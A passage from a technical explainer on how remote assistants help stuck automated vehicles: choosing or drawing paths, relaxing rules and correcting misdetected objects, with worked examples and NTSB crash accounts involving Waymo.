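Suppose the example street also has an empty loading bay to the right of the lorry. Branches of the tree spread left over the centre line and right into the bay, while those that head for the lorry or the cones end there. Ideally the assistant would see a path on each side and the option of waiting. The developers have to add the waiting option separately, because the tree contains only lines of a set length and a waiting vehicle doesn't follow one.

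The length of the paths determines whether the list includes both ways round the lorry. Schitz groups paths by where they end. If they end level with the lorry, one path finishes in the left-hand lane and the other in the bay, so they form two groups. But if they are long enough to return to the right-hand lane beyond the box, both finish at nearly the same spot, and the software would treat them as one group and offer only the better one, leaving the assistant unaware of the other. Grouping paths by their whole shape, or by the side on which they pass each obstacle, would prevent this.

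The tree search favours paths that don't cross lane markings, as Majstorović and colleagues note, so it would probably rank the bay first. The assistant may have reason to choose differently. If the lorry's driver is unloading on that side, the bay may be empty now and full of boxes a few seconds later, which the grid does not show.

### Paths that need a relaxed rule

These early planners don't know where the vehicle is going, so *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović and Diermeyer, 2023) describes them as impractical for automated driving. The planner it proposes uses the vehicle's detailed map and destination. It also searches for paths that the vehicle isn't normally allowed to take because they leave its operational design domain, for example by crossing a parking area or a solid line.

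When the vehicle can't continue within its normal limits, it asks for help and temporarily adds the obstacles it has detected to its map. It then allows a predefined set of extra areas and manoeuvres. A modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, looks for the best few routes, usually three. A refined rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) algorithm turns each route into a path the car can drive, including any reversing. The assistant sees the paths in a 3D scene, each with a list of the limits it would relax, and the best-ranked path appears in green. After the assistant chooses a path, the ADS checks that the choice is valid and drives it, and it can still stop and ask for help again. The normal limits return once the vehicle passes the obstacle.

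The cost of each stretch of a route is $w_1 d + w_2/p$, where *d* is its length and *p* is a preference value that is higher for more acceptable ground. In their simulation, Majstorović and Diermeyer ranked bus driveways highest, followed by parking areas, pavements, off-road ground and finally crossing a solid line. The table uses this order for the example street, assuming that the centre line is solid and the loading bay counts as a parking area. The lengths, the weights ($w_1$ = 1, $w_2$ = 20) and the preference values are invented, and each path counts as a single stretch.

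| Way past the lorry | Length | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the loading bay | 34 m | 4 | 34 + 20/4 = 39 |
| Over the pavement | 33 m | 3 | 33 + 20/3 = 39.7 |
| Across the solid line | 31 m | 1 | 31 + 20/1 = 51 |

The planner would recommend the loading bay, which seems sensible. If a van then parked in the bay, the planner would recommend the pavement, although most drivers would rather cross an empty lane than drive where people walk. The assistant can overrule the recommendation, and Majstorović and Diermeyer say experts still need to settle which relaxations to allow. When one stretch needs two relaxations, the published formula adds their preference values and so penalises the stretch less than if it needed only one. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that the number of relaxations should count against a path.

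An assistant who picks one of these paths also permits the vehicle to leave the normal limits. In this design, the assistant is responsible for the legality of leaving them, while the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely. This division is harder to apply on the road than to state, because the assistant's decision to allow the path creates much of the danger that the ADS then has to manage.

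Majstorović and Diermeyer tested the planner in simulation, using fairly simple scenes. In the driving simulator CARLA, where they set the destination by hand, it found two ways round an obstacle and recommended the one across a parking area. When connected to Autoware, an open-source ADS, it offered a single path that relaxed two limits. The tests show that the planner can work with an ADS, but Majstorović and Diermeyer had not yet studied whether it makes assistants faster or less stressed, as they hope it will.

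### Remote help as one behaviour among several

A planner of this kind is hard to add to an existing ADS because it must be deeply integrated with the software. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using an arbitration graph, a tree whose leaves are driving behaviours such as following the lane. Each behaviour has one condition for becoming available and another for staying active, and the branching points choose among the available behaviours by priority or cost.

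Le Large and colleagues add remote help as another leaf with the highest priority. Adding it requires no changes to the other behaviours. The leaf becomes available after the vehicle has stood still for 25 seconds and stays active until the remote assistant hands the task back to the ADS.

In this system, the person changes the limits within which the planner works, and the planner returns one trajectory to approve or reject. After a rejection, the person changes the limits again. Le Large and colleagues class this as collaborative planning, like the 2023 planner, but here the person proposes where the vehicle may go and the software computes the path. On the example street, the assistant could let the planner use the loading bay while leaving the left-hand lane off limits.

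They demonstrated the system in two simulated scenes. In one, a vehicle stopped because its perception software mistook a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle. The person moved the point where the vehicle had to stop, and the planner produced a trajectory straight through the smoke. In the other, a concrete barrier blocked a lane with solid lines on both sides, and the person added the hard shoulder to the drivable area.

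In the manhole scene, the vehicle stood still for 55 seconds. It waited 25 seconds before asking for help, the person took 26 to understand the scene and move the limit, and approving the trajectory took 4 more. We can't tell from one demonstration how fast trained assistants would be, but the trigger causes the initial delay, which would therefore affect every request. A fixed 25-second wait is also too short at a long red light, and Le Large and colleagues suggest adapting it to the situation.

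The remote assistant has to watch the whole manoeuvre because the vehicle is operating outside its normal limits. The vehicle took another 17 seconds to pass the manhole and return to normal driving, during which the assistant could not help another vehicle. Tests with real vehicles had not yet been done.

### Learning which paths to propose

A company can train a model on paths that people have already drawn, instead of writing rules about pavements and solid lines. Motional's assistants often draw a path around an obstacle for the vehicle to follow, and *A Path Forward* (Butron, 2022) explains how Motional planned to reuse those paths. After the vehicle has followed one, the company has the path and a record of everything the vehicle perceived, including how far the path stayed from other road users. It can train a neural network on this data without extra labelling. When a vehicle next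 gets stuck in a similar place, the network proposes a path for the assistant to review and approve. Failed paths can serve as examples of what to avoid.

Butron, a Motional engineer, sees a successful drive as strong evidence that the remote assistant's solution worked. But one success doesn't show that the assistant chose the best way round, and a path that took a vehicle past a lorry while nothing was coming may be a poor example for a busier street.

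Motional also intended to have assistants judge a new model's proposals before loading the model into vehicles. At that stage a bad proposal would only need to be rejected, but an assistant who approved proposals too readily would let a faulty model through. Butron gives no figures on how good the proposed paths were.

*User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a Waymo patent application, still has the assistant choose among several paths but provides more information about each. In its example, a car is stranded in the middle of a junction. The screen shows a path around the car with a confidence level of 94% and a journey time of 15 minutes, and a turn into another street with a confidence level of 98% and a journey time of 25 minutes. If these percentages were true chances of success, then over 100 attempts the path around the car would save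 1,000 minutes but fail four more times, so it would be quicker on average unless each failure added more than 250 minutes. This calculation leaves out danger, which may matter more than time, and a planner's confidence level may not be a true probability.

The software can also hide paths whose confidence falls below a threshold, and alert the assistant if none passes. A threshold of 95% would hide the path around the stranded car. This is a drawback, because a vehicle often requests help when its confidence is too low, and a person may be able to approve a low-confidence path at a glance. Like the Zoox application, this one doesn't show what the company uses.

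### When the right path is missing

The main weakness of all these designs is that the right path may not be on the list. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of guiding vehicles through road works, assumes that a vehicle using its path-selection tool can still plan possible paths but lacks legal permission or enough confidence to use them. The tool offers up to three paths forward, and three fixed paths backward in case something blocks the way ahead or the vehicle needs to reposition itself. On the example street, a vehicle that has stopped too close to the lorry to steer around it would need one of the backward paths first.

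The best measurements of how often a good path is available come from small wheeled robots that drive on pavements. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,000 difficult scenes from a university campus, with junctions, pedestrians and kerbs. For each scene, a planner computed 64 candidate paths, which the researchers compared with the path a human remote operator had driven. On average, the planner's first choice was 1.64 metres from the human's path, while the closest of the 64 was only 0.39 metres away. So the planner usually found a good path but ranked another one higher, which is when a person's choice helps most.

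Peng and colleagues had a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text, choose from the planner's 18 highest-scoring candidates. This reduced the average distance to 1.16 metres, closing almost two-fifths of the gap. On easy stretches, the model did worse than the planner. These results are encouraging for interactive path planning, but a remote assistant sees about three paths, not 64, and the software may have left out the good one. Peng and colleagues found that keeping the highest-scoring candidates worked better than picking paths that were spread out. If only three are shown, however, the highest-scoring paths might all go round the same side of the lorry.

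A list of paths also goes out of date while someone is choosing from it. The robot's planner computes new candidates at least five times a second, and the language model needs a second or more to answer. Peng and colleagues therefore treat a late answer as a preference for new candidates of a similar shape, and this preference fades with time. In simulation, the robot still succeeded in more than 80% of runs with delays of up to five seconds, whereas two simpler ways of using late answers broke down beyond delays of two or three seconds. The method wouldn't transfer directly to human assistants. If the preference fades with a time constant of four seconds, which is typical of their settings, an answer that took 20 seconds has less than 1% of its original weight. A vehicle that waits for a person has to stand still, or accept older answers and check them more carefully.

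Choosing a path from the list doesn't help if the grid used to compute the paths is wrong. In one of Schitz's real drives, barrier tape closed off part of the road, and the lidar detected some of the tape close to the car but none of it farther away. The person was using a different tool and marked out by hand where the car could go, but a planner that computed candidates from the same grid could have run all of them through the tape. If the ADS makes the opposite error, classifying the cardboard box as solid and finding no room to steer around it, the list will be empty because the tree will contain no path back into the right-hand lane, however many branches it grows.

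An assistant must therefore be able to reject the whole list and correct the assumption behind it. Winter and Nihalani's design allows this for predictions about other road users. If the ADS wrongly predicts that the stranded car will drive off, the assistant can delete that prediction, and the software computes new paths.

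## Drawing or editing a path

When none of the vehicle's own paths is suitable, the assistant can supply one by clicking a few points on the road, marking out a strip for the vehicle to stay inside, or changing the path the vehicle had planned. This takes more work than picking a path from a list. The ADS still chooses the vehicle's speed and exact line, and it can refuse the path.

### From clicks to a line on the road

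The most common form is waypoint guidance. As Majstorović and colleagues describe it, the assistant clicks points on a camera image or a map, and software fits a path through them. The vehicle then plans its own trajectory along that path, accounting for what its sensors detect. On the street with the lorry, six clicks might be enough: one to move the vehicle over the centre line, three alongside the lorry, one beyond the box and one back in the right-hand lane.

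*Corridor-Based Shared Autonomy for Teleoperated Driving* traces the idea to STRIPE, a 1990s system for an off-road vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The vehicle sent a single picture, the operator clicked a route on it, and the vehicle drove the route while the next picture was on its way. A vehicle that steers itself between waypoints doesn't need a fast connection. In STRIPE, sending the waypoints and getting a new picture back took 12.9 seconds on average. NASA's Mars rovers worked similarly, but their operators had to send a whole day's movements in advance.

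A click on a camera picture gives only a direction, so the software also needs the position of the ground to locate the point. On flat ground, with a camera at height *h* and a click at an angle θ below the horizon, the point lies *h* / tan θ ahead. If the camera is 1.6 metres up, clicking half a degree too high places a point meant to be 10 metres away about 60 centimetres too far, and one meant to be 40 metres away about 11 metres too far. A slope adds to the error. Clicking on a view from above, which software builds from the vehicle's sensor data, avoids this problem.

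But people also make mistakes when they draw on maps. In *MRReP* (2026), 16 people drew paths for a mobile robot, trying to match a line taped on the floor. When they drew a straight line on a flat map, the median share of the path inside the target was 97%. For a line with several 45-degree turns, it fell to 65.7%. With mixed reality, which overlays the drawing on the real surroundings, the median was 100% for both lines. An assistant in another city can't draw on the real street and, much like the people using the map, has to look at one view and click on another. The path past the lorry also has several turns, like the line that people drew less accurately on the map.

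### How closely the vehicle follows

A Zoox patent application gives the fullest description of what happens after the click. In one version of the method that Caldwell, Gogna and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Control and Guidance*, set out, the exchange has six steps:

1. The software checks that guidance is possible at all. For example, the vehicle must be moving at less than 15 mph, with working cameras on all sides, no faults and a delay of no more than 300 milliseconds.
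2. The assistant clicks a waypoint inside a strip that the software has marked as drivable. The waypoint must lie within a set distance of the previous one, such as 7 metres. The assistant can also set the direction in which the vehicle should face there.
3. The assistant's computer checks the waypoint against safety rules, such as a minimum distance from objects and from the edge of the road, and sends it.
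4. The vehicle repeats the check with its own sensor data. It also works out whether it can turn sharply enough to reach the point at the requested angle.
5. The vehicle computes a trajectory and drives to the waypoint at no more than 15 mph, or more slowly if the surroundings require it. The example for a school zone is 7 mph.
6. If the next waypoint has arrived and passed the checks, the vehicle drives on without stopping. If not, it stops where it is.

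The planner can treat a waypoint as a constraint, so that the vehicle must pass through it at the set angle. It can instead apply a penalty that rises with the vehicle's distance from the waypoint, so that the vehicle may miss it slightly to avoid something. Caldwell and colleagues suggest letting the vehicle stray from the line between two waypoints by half its width or its full width, which is 1 or 2 metres for a car 2 metres wide.

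A deviation of half the vehicle's width is enough to get round a cone that has rolled into the path. The example street doesn't have room for a full width. If the left-hand lane is 3 metres wide, a car in the middle of it has half a metre on each side, and a two-metre deviation would put it against the lorry or on the pavement. In a narrow gap, the minimum distances from objects and road edges therefore determine how far the vehicle can move sideways. The vehicle also gives way to anyone it expects to enter the path, and it follows slower traffic moving in the same direction.

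Waypoints are close together, and a car at 15 mph covers 7 metres in about a second, so an assistant who places one point at a time will make the car stop at nearly every one. Majstorović and colleagues mention this stop-and-go driving as a drawback of waypoint guidance in general. Sending several points together avoids most of the stops.

### When a waypoint breaks a rule

If a waypoint fails the vehicle's check, the vehicle rejects it, stops at the last valid one and waits. It can also send the assistant the reason, for instance that the point is too close to a concrete barrier, so the assistant knows to move the point.

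Stopping is safe only if the last valid waypoint is a reasonable place for the vehicle to stand. On the example street, suppose the first three waypoints are valid and the fourth is too close to the box. The vehicle would stop beside the lorry, in the lane for oncoming traffic. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that a vehicle in an opposing lane should face along the lane to block as little of it as possible, but it would still block most of a narrow street.

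Checking the whole set of waypoints before the vehicle crosses the centre line would be safer, but a check made from behind the lorry can't cover ground that the lorry hides. The application allows an assistant to send waypoints in groups, so the assistant could place an early waypoint where the vehicle's sensors have a view past the lorry without the vehicle entering the other lane, then add the rest from there.

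The guidance ends when the assistant or the software releases the vehicle, for example once a waypoint lies within half a metre of the vehicle's original route.

### Marking a corridor

An assistant who sets waypoints must judge whether the vehicle will fit. Schitz and colleagues describe a case where the waypoints look sensible on the screen, but the car's body would hit an obstacle during a turn. Only a simulation with the car's real dimensions reveals the collision. They propose that the assistant mark a corridor instead and let the software plan the path inside it.

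The remote assistant places a few poses, each a position with a direction. Software joins them with a smooth centre line and adds an edge on each side at a fixed distance. The centre line is a pair of seventh-degree polynomials, one for each coordinate, with 16 coefficients in total. Position, direction, curvature and the rate of change of curvature at the two ends fix ten of these, leaving six to adjust the shape. Matching the curvature matters because a car can't change its steering angle instantly.

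The centre line may run straight through obstacles, since it is only a starting point. The software then improves it with a version of CHOMP, the method for adjusting paths in small steps that Schitz also used for computed candidate paths. It looks for the path ξ that solves

$$\min_{\xi}\; f_{\text{obs}}(\xi)+\lambda f_{\text{smooth}}(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C\xi\le d$$

The first term rises as the car, modelled as three circles, gets closer to an obstacle. The second penalises uneven paths, and λ sets the balance between the two. The inequality keeps the path within the edges of the corridor, whereas being close to an obstacle only adds to the total being minimised. If the corridor left no room for the car, the method could therefore return a path that hits something, so the vehicle would need a separate collision check before driving it.

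The width of the corridor determines how far the vehicle can move sideways. In a corridor 5 metres wide, a car represented by circles with a radius of 1.1 metres can move its centre 1.4 metres to either side of the middle. A wider corridor gives the planner more room to get round obstacles, but it also lets the vehicle go more places the assistant didn't intend.

Schitz and colleagues tested the method in a simulated street where several objects blocked the lane and the sensors had missed a traffic island. The remote assistant placed one pose to steer clear of the island and another where the car should return to its lane. The resulting corridor contained three obstacles, and the software found a smooth path between them in 0.14 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor. The island posed no danger because it lay outside the corridor. A wider corridor might have included it, and the planner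 would then have treated it as open road.

This was one scene with no moving objects. The method did not yet limit how sharply the path could bend, and it could not plan reversing. A later version in *Interactive Corridor-Based Path Planning for Teleoperated Driving* computes the path from lidar data as the vehicle drives, so it can respond to obstacles that were out of sight when the person marked the corridor.

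### Changing the vehicle's own plan

Often only part of the vehicle's plan needs to change. *Methods and Systems for using Remote Assistance to Maneuver an Autonomous Vehicle* (Sucan, Herbach and Winter, 2022), a Waymo patent application, describes a stopped vehicle that sends the assistant one or more possible paths to a point beyond an obstruction. The assistant can approve a path, change its details or draw a new one on the map. The display marks any part that needs approval, such as a U-turn or a stretch in reverse, and shows where the vehicle would temporarily allow a smaller gap between itself and its surroundings.

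Software divides the route into segments separated by checkpoints, and the vehicle reports its progress at each checkpoint. The assistant can follow the manoeuvre and stop it. The vehicle doesn't need a new instruction at a checkpoint, as it does at a Zoox waypoint.

The assistant can also change the planner's limits without editing the path, as in Le Large and colleagues' two simulated scenes. In their system, the assistant sends approval to the vehicle as a continuous signal rather than a single message, to guard against a broken connection.

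### Setting the speed as well

In trajectory guidance, the person supplies the path and the speed along it, and the vehicle only has to follow. The person can enter the path with the same mouse clicks on the same map as in waypoint guidance, but Majstorović and colleagues class trajectory guidance as remote driving because the person does the perceiving and all of the planning.

| | Waypoints | Corridor | Trajectory |
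|---|---|---|---|
| The person supplies | Points to pass through or near | The edges of the usable strip | The exact line and the speed |
| The vehicle works out | Its line near the points, and its speed | Its line within the strip, and its speed | Steering and braking to stay on the trajectory |
| If a cyclist is about to enter the path | The vehicle slows down or waits | The vehicle slows down or waits, if its planner handles moving objects | The person stops the vehicle, or an emergency stop does |
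| If the sensors have missed a traffic island | The vehicle clears it only if it stays close to the points | The vehicle clears it if the island lies outside the strip | The vehicle clears it if the person's line does |

Trajectory guidance can rescue a vehicle whose perception has failed, which waypoint guidance usually can't. But the remote assistant has to watch the whole manoeuvre and is responsible for its safety. In an early version by Gnatzig and colleagues, the vehicle stopped every few metres unless the assistant had already supplied the next piece of the trajectory.

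*Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) describes a test of a mouse-and-keyboard version on a track near Aachen, Germany. The operator clicked six or seven points over about 60 metres. Software joined them with a smooth curve and assigned each point a speed, slower on bends. The vehicle checked that the trajectory was feasible and safe, the operator approved it, and the vehicle drove it. Either the operator or the vehicle could trigger an emergency stop.

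One experienced operator guided a driverless taxi with passengers through a mock construction site 14 times, first seven times by direct control with a steering wheel and pedals, then seven times by trajectory guidance. Trajectory guidance took 72.6 seconds on average, compared with 56.7 for direct control. Planning took 21.4 of the 72.6 seconds. The driving was about 10% faster than under direct control, even though the paths were longer and kept farther from the obstacles. Neither average includes the handover, which took 35.7 seconds each time. Including it brings the totals to about 108 and 92 seconds, so trajectory guidance took 17% longer than direct control, rather than 28%.

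The comparison slightly favours trajectory guidance, because the operator had already driven through the site seven times before using it. The test also included no moving traffic, and average speeds were only a little over 4 km/h. On a busy street, the situation could easily change during 21 seconds of planning. The operator could reject the outdated trajectory but would then have to draw another. In waypoint guidance, the vehicle can handle many such changes by adjusting its speed or line.

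### A driveway, a cyclist and a kerb

The companies describe drawn paths only briefly. Zoox's assistants may suggest a path for the vehicle to follow, and Tesla's may change a vehicle's "trajectory or driving path". Waymo has published the clearest example, in which a vehicle was on a narrow, blocked street and a lorry needed to get through. Waymo's vehicles don't normally drive over private driveways, but the assistant guided this one onto a driveway to make room. Waymo describes such a proposal as a path "for the vehicle to consider".

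The Waymo vehicle that waited for a cyclist before taking a suggested route was very probably on the same street, since the video Waymo's letter to Senator Markey refers to comes from the same explanation of the service. Once the road was clear, the vehicle backed up to create space. The assistant then proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. The assistant had to decide where the vehicle should go but not when, which is the practical advantage of leaving speed and timing to the ADS. Under trajectory guidance, the operator would have had to notice the cyclist or rely on an emergency stop.

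A path can also be useful after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers hit a nine-year-old pupil who had run out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the vehicle braked and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived.

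The investigators do not say whether the assistant drew a path or asked the vehicle to pull over. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped vehicle onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it told the senator the following month that it had never used the tool outside training, so this was presumably ordinary guidance. An ADS can find a line to the kerb without difficulty. It is harder to judge whether a vehicle that has just hit a child may move at all, which depends on where the child has gone, whether anyone is helping and whether the vehicle should stay put for the police. A person who can see the street and speak to the emergency services is better placed to judge that.

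### Can a drawn path help a vehicle that found none?

In *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, Feiler and Diermeyer doubt that this kind of guidance makes sense. They ask why a vehicle should be able to continue by itself after a person has proposed a path, when it could not a moment earlier. Planners usually search all the free space. If a drivable path exists and the planner has not found it, they argue, "the problem probably lies in perception, not planning", and drawing a path doesn't correct perception.

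Suppose the ADS mistakes an empty cardboard box for a solid obstacle and finds no room to steer back into its lane. The remote assistant sees that the box is empty and draws a path over it. The vehicle rejects the path because its map still shows a solid obstacle, and it will reject any other path over the box for the same reason. Developers could give the assistant's judgment priority over the vehicle's sensors, but the check would then no longer protect anyone if the assistant were wrong.

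The smoking manhole cover in the simulation by Le Large and colleagues also involved a perception fault, but there the person got the vehicle through by changing the planner's limits. The new limit let the planner ignore the supposed obstacle until the person handed the task back to the ADS, even if the smoke hid something real.

However, the argument assumes that a planner searches everywhere the vehicle could physically go. On public roads, planners search a smaller area because developers forbid some of the free space. Caldwell and colleagues give examples such as rules against crossing a double yellow line, entering oncoming lanes or leaving the road surface. A vehicle can therefore perceive a blocked street perfectly and still have no permitted path. Waymo's driveway and the correctly detected concrete barrier in the other simulated scene are both examples. Majstorović and Diermeyer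 designed their planner for this situation.

Sometimes the vehicle lacks information that its sensors can't provide. An obstruction may extend beyond their range, or a worker may be waving traffic in a particular direction. Motional's assistants can send a vehicle into an outer lane when it could wait but waiting would be slow. The vehicle already has a path in that case, but the assistant knows of a better one.

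Planners also have faults, and Motional's experience suggests that these can matter a great deal. The company says that unusual static obstacles account for a smaller share of its requests than before because lane changing and avoidance, which are mostly planning skills, have improved. This evidence is indirect, because better perception may also have helped. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many stuck vehicles have a perception fault and how many lack permission or a capable planner, so the "probably" in the objection remains untested.

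If a vehicle lacks only permission, the assistant can approve crossing the line or using the hard shoulder and let the planner find the path. This is often better than drawing a path, as it takes less work and avoids badly placed clicks. However, a drawn path limits what the assistant permits. Permission to use private driveways would cover every driveway on the street, including one where a child is playing. If the assistant draws a path over one driveway, the vehicle may use only that strip, and only for that manoeuvre.

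The objection therefore applies to false obstacles, but it doesn't rule out drawn paths in general. The assistant has to find out which problem the vehicle has, and the reason attached to a rejected waypoint can help. If the vehicle refuses because the waypoint lies across a solid line, the assistant can decide whether to allow the crossing. If it refuses because of an object that appears on video to be only steam, moving the waypoint a metre to the left probably won't help, and the assistant has to correct the vehicle's classification of the object instead.

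## Correcting what the vehicle thinks an object is

When the ADS mistakes an empty cardboard box for a solid obstacle, the remote assistant can correct the error directly through object reclassification. This changes the vehicle's description of the street, and the planning software, which was already working properly, then plans a path from the corrected description. Reclassification takes little effort, but a wrong correction can do more harm than a badly placed waypoint.

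### Why vehicles stop for harmless things

Detection software gives each possible object a confidence score, and developers choose the threshold above which the vehicle treats the object as real. Feiler and Diermeyer describe this choice as a dilemma. With a low threshold, the vehicle overlooks fewer real objects but stops for more false positives, which are detections of objects that don't exist. A high threshold has the opposite effect, and no threshold minimises both errors.

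Suppose a vehicle's sensors pick up 1,000 real obstacles and 10,000 patches of steam, spray or stray reflection over several weeks. At a threshold of 0.5, the software misses 20 of the obstacles and mistakes 50 of the patches for obstacles. At 0.2, it misses only 2 obstacles but mistakes 400 patches for obstacles. Most developers would accept the 350 extra false alarms to catch 18 more obstacles, since a missed obstacle can cause a crash and a false alarm usually causes a delay.

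Better software can reduce both errors. Feiler and Diermeyer cite methods that combine several detection algorithms, raise the score of an object that several sensors detect, or remove reflections by modeling how radar waves bounce. Some false positives remain despite all of these methods.

The box is a different problem because it is there. The sensors get a clear signal from it, so raising the threshold wouldn't remove it, but the software can't classify it. Feiler and Diermeyer call such things indeterminate objects, and their examples include debris, lost cargo, packaging, small branches and steaming gully covers. The training data may have contained no labelled examples, or the vehicle may be somewhere the developers didn't foresee. Without a class, the software has no good basis for predicting whether the object will move or whether a wheel can safely roll over it, so the cautious choice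 is to treat it as a rock.

### Class, state or nothing at all

An assistant who sees that the vehicle has misjudged an object can reclassify it, change the state the vehicle has assigned to it, or tell the vehicle to ignore it. These corrections remove different amounts of protection.

| Correction | Example | What the ADS changes | What a mistake can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | An "unknown obstacle" is an empty cardboard box | How it expects the object to move, how much room it leaves, whether it may drive over it | The vehicle handles the object by the wrong rules |
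| New state | A school bus's red lights are off | The traffic rule that applies at the moment | The vehicle breaks a rule that is still in force |
| Ignore | The shape above a manhole is steam | The planner stops treating the detection as an obstacle | The vehicle drives into whatever is there |

Reclassifying an object can leave most of the protection against hitting it in place. If the assistant tells the ADS that an unknown shape is a parked trailer, the vehicle must still avoid hitting it. For the same reason, a new class may not free a stuck vehicle. Calling the object an empty box helps only if the planner already has a rule that allows driving over empty boxes. This may be why, in one claim of the Zoox patent application by Lockwood and colleagues, the assistant's signal both reclassifies the object and commands the vehicle to ignore it, so that the vehicle can travel past.

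A correction to an object's state goes out of date faster than a correction to its class. The box will still be a box in a minute, but a bus driver can switch on the red lights a second after the assistant has looked at them. A state correction therefore needs an expiry time, or the vehicle has to keep watching the lights and cancel the correction if they change.

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) suggests that assistants could also correct the vehicle's detailed map, the space it considers drivable and its predictions of how others will move. One example of correcting a prediction, from the Waymo patent application on recommended paths, is deleting the prediction that a stranded car will drive off.

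A person can also add something the software has missed. In *Happily Error After* (2023), a study of a robot that handles objects on a table, people compared a camera picture with the robot's virtual scene and used a menu to add any missing object. The robot could then pick up the object, and its planner avoided hitting it. Adding an object by mistake is the safer error, because an obstacle that doesn't exist only causes delay. But adding objects rarely fits the way driverless vehicles request help. A vehicle that has overlooked a piece of barrier tape won't request help with it, so the assistant would have to notice the tape while dealing with something else.

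### Drawing round the problem

Feiler and Diermeyer built a working version of the "ignore" correction in 2021. They knew of earlier ideas, including a handling robot whose operator pointed out objects it couldn't find, and an Uber patent for asking a remote centre about indeterminate objects, but no published system that did this for a road vehicle. Theirs works as follows:

1. The vehicle stops because its planner finds no drivable path. It sends the assistant its video, its list of detected objects, its occupancy grid, its intended behaviour and its current trajectory.
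2. The assistant sees these in one 3D scene. Software projects the camera pictures onto a sphere around the vehicle and draws the objects, lidar reflections and occupied cells in front of them.
3. The assistant clicks points on the ground to draw a polygon around the mistaken detection.
4. The software finds every detection inside the polygon and tags it as ignored.
5. In planning mode, the screen shows which detections the polygon affects and what path the vehicle would now take. The vehicle stays where it is.
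6. The assistant confirms by switching to driving mode, and the vehicle drives the path at limited speed. The assistant watches the marked area and withdraws the polygon if the area stops being safe to drive on.

In normal driving, the perception software sends its output straight to the planner. When a remote assistant corrects what the vehicle thinks an object is, an extra piece of software between the two passes an edited copy of that output to the planner. The perception software and the planner don't change.

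The tag has to apply to both the object list and the grid. If the assistant removed the box only from the list, the planner would still treat the cells where the box lies as occupied, and the vehicle would stay put.

The preview in planning mode lets the assistant test a correction at no risk, before the vehicle moves. On the example street, the assistant draws round the box and checks the new path. If the path now leads past the lorry and back into the right-hand lane, the box was the problem. If the vehicle still plans to wait, something else is blocking it, perhaps a cone. The preview can't show whether the box is empty. The assistant has only the video to judge that, and a box that the wind has just pushed along the road is more likely to be empty than one that hasn't moved.

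The polygon's main weakness is that it marks an area rather than a specific object. The software Feiler and Diermeyer describe tags whatever it detects inside the polygon. If a child steps into the marked area while the vehicle is in driving mode, the ADS could ignore the child as well, and stopping in time would depend on the assistant. Feiler and Diermeyer make the assistant responsible for the marked area and the vehicle responsible for everything outside it. Tying the command to one tracked object, as the wording of the Zoox claim suggests, would reduce this risk in the object list. A grid is harder to fix because its cells aren't tied to particular objects, although software could keep reacting to any cell whose contents are moving.

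Feiler and Diermeyer want a speed limit low enough to give the assistant time to withdraw the polygon, but they name no figure. Suppose the assistant needs 1.5 seconds to notice the child and press a key, the messages in both directions take 0.3 seconds in total, and the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². From 10 km/h, it stops after about 6 metres. From 30 km/h, it needs almost 24 metres and would cross the whole polygon before the withdrawal took effect.

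### Five tests in a simulator

Feiler and Diermeyer tried the system in a driving simulator, with five kinds of detection in front of the vehicle:

- a false object in the list, with nothing in the grid
- false occupied cells in the grid, with nothing in the list
- a false detection in both
- false occupied cells one metre in front of a real object
- a correct detection, which the assistant should leave alone.

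When the vehicle had stopped without reason, the operator could correct its perception, and the vehicle drove on. The operator also recognised when the vehicle had stopped for a real object.

These were easy feasibility tests. The false objects in the list had no lidar reflections behind them, so the operator saw a solid block on the screen but an empty road in the video. A real cardboard box would appear in the video too. The vehicle's planner only drove straight ahead and stopped for anything in the way, so the tests didn't show whether a normal planner would find a sensible route once the assistant had cleared part of the road. Feiler and Diermeyer don't report how many people used the system, how long they took or how often they made mistakes. They expected the work to be less demanding than remote driving but left measuring this to later studies.

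The test with a real object one metre behind the false cells is closest in difficulty to a real street, because the polygon has to end in the gap between them. At 10 metres, the half-degree slip that shifts a waypoint by 60 centimetres would still leave the real object outside the polygon. At 20 metres, it would move the point about 2.5 metres and include the real object. The assistant should therefore let the vehicle creep forward before drawing the polygon, or carefully check the list of affected detections in planning mode.

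The simulation also left out the mobile network. Feiler and Diermeyer estimate from published measurements that the network would add a delay of at least 45 to 59 milliseconds. This delay affects the assistant's supervision of the marked area but does not slow the vehicle's own reactions. The system did not deal with maps either, which can contain obstacles that no longer exist, but Feiler and Diermeyer suggest extending it to cover them.

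### A school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, sent a query about the state of an object and received the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic and no central divider. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

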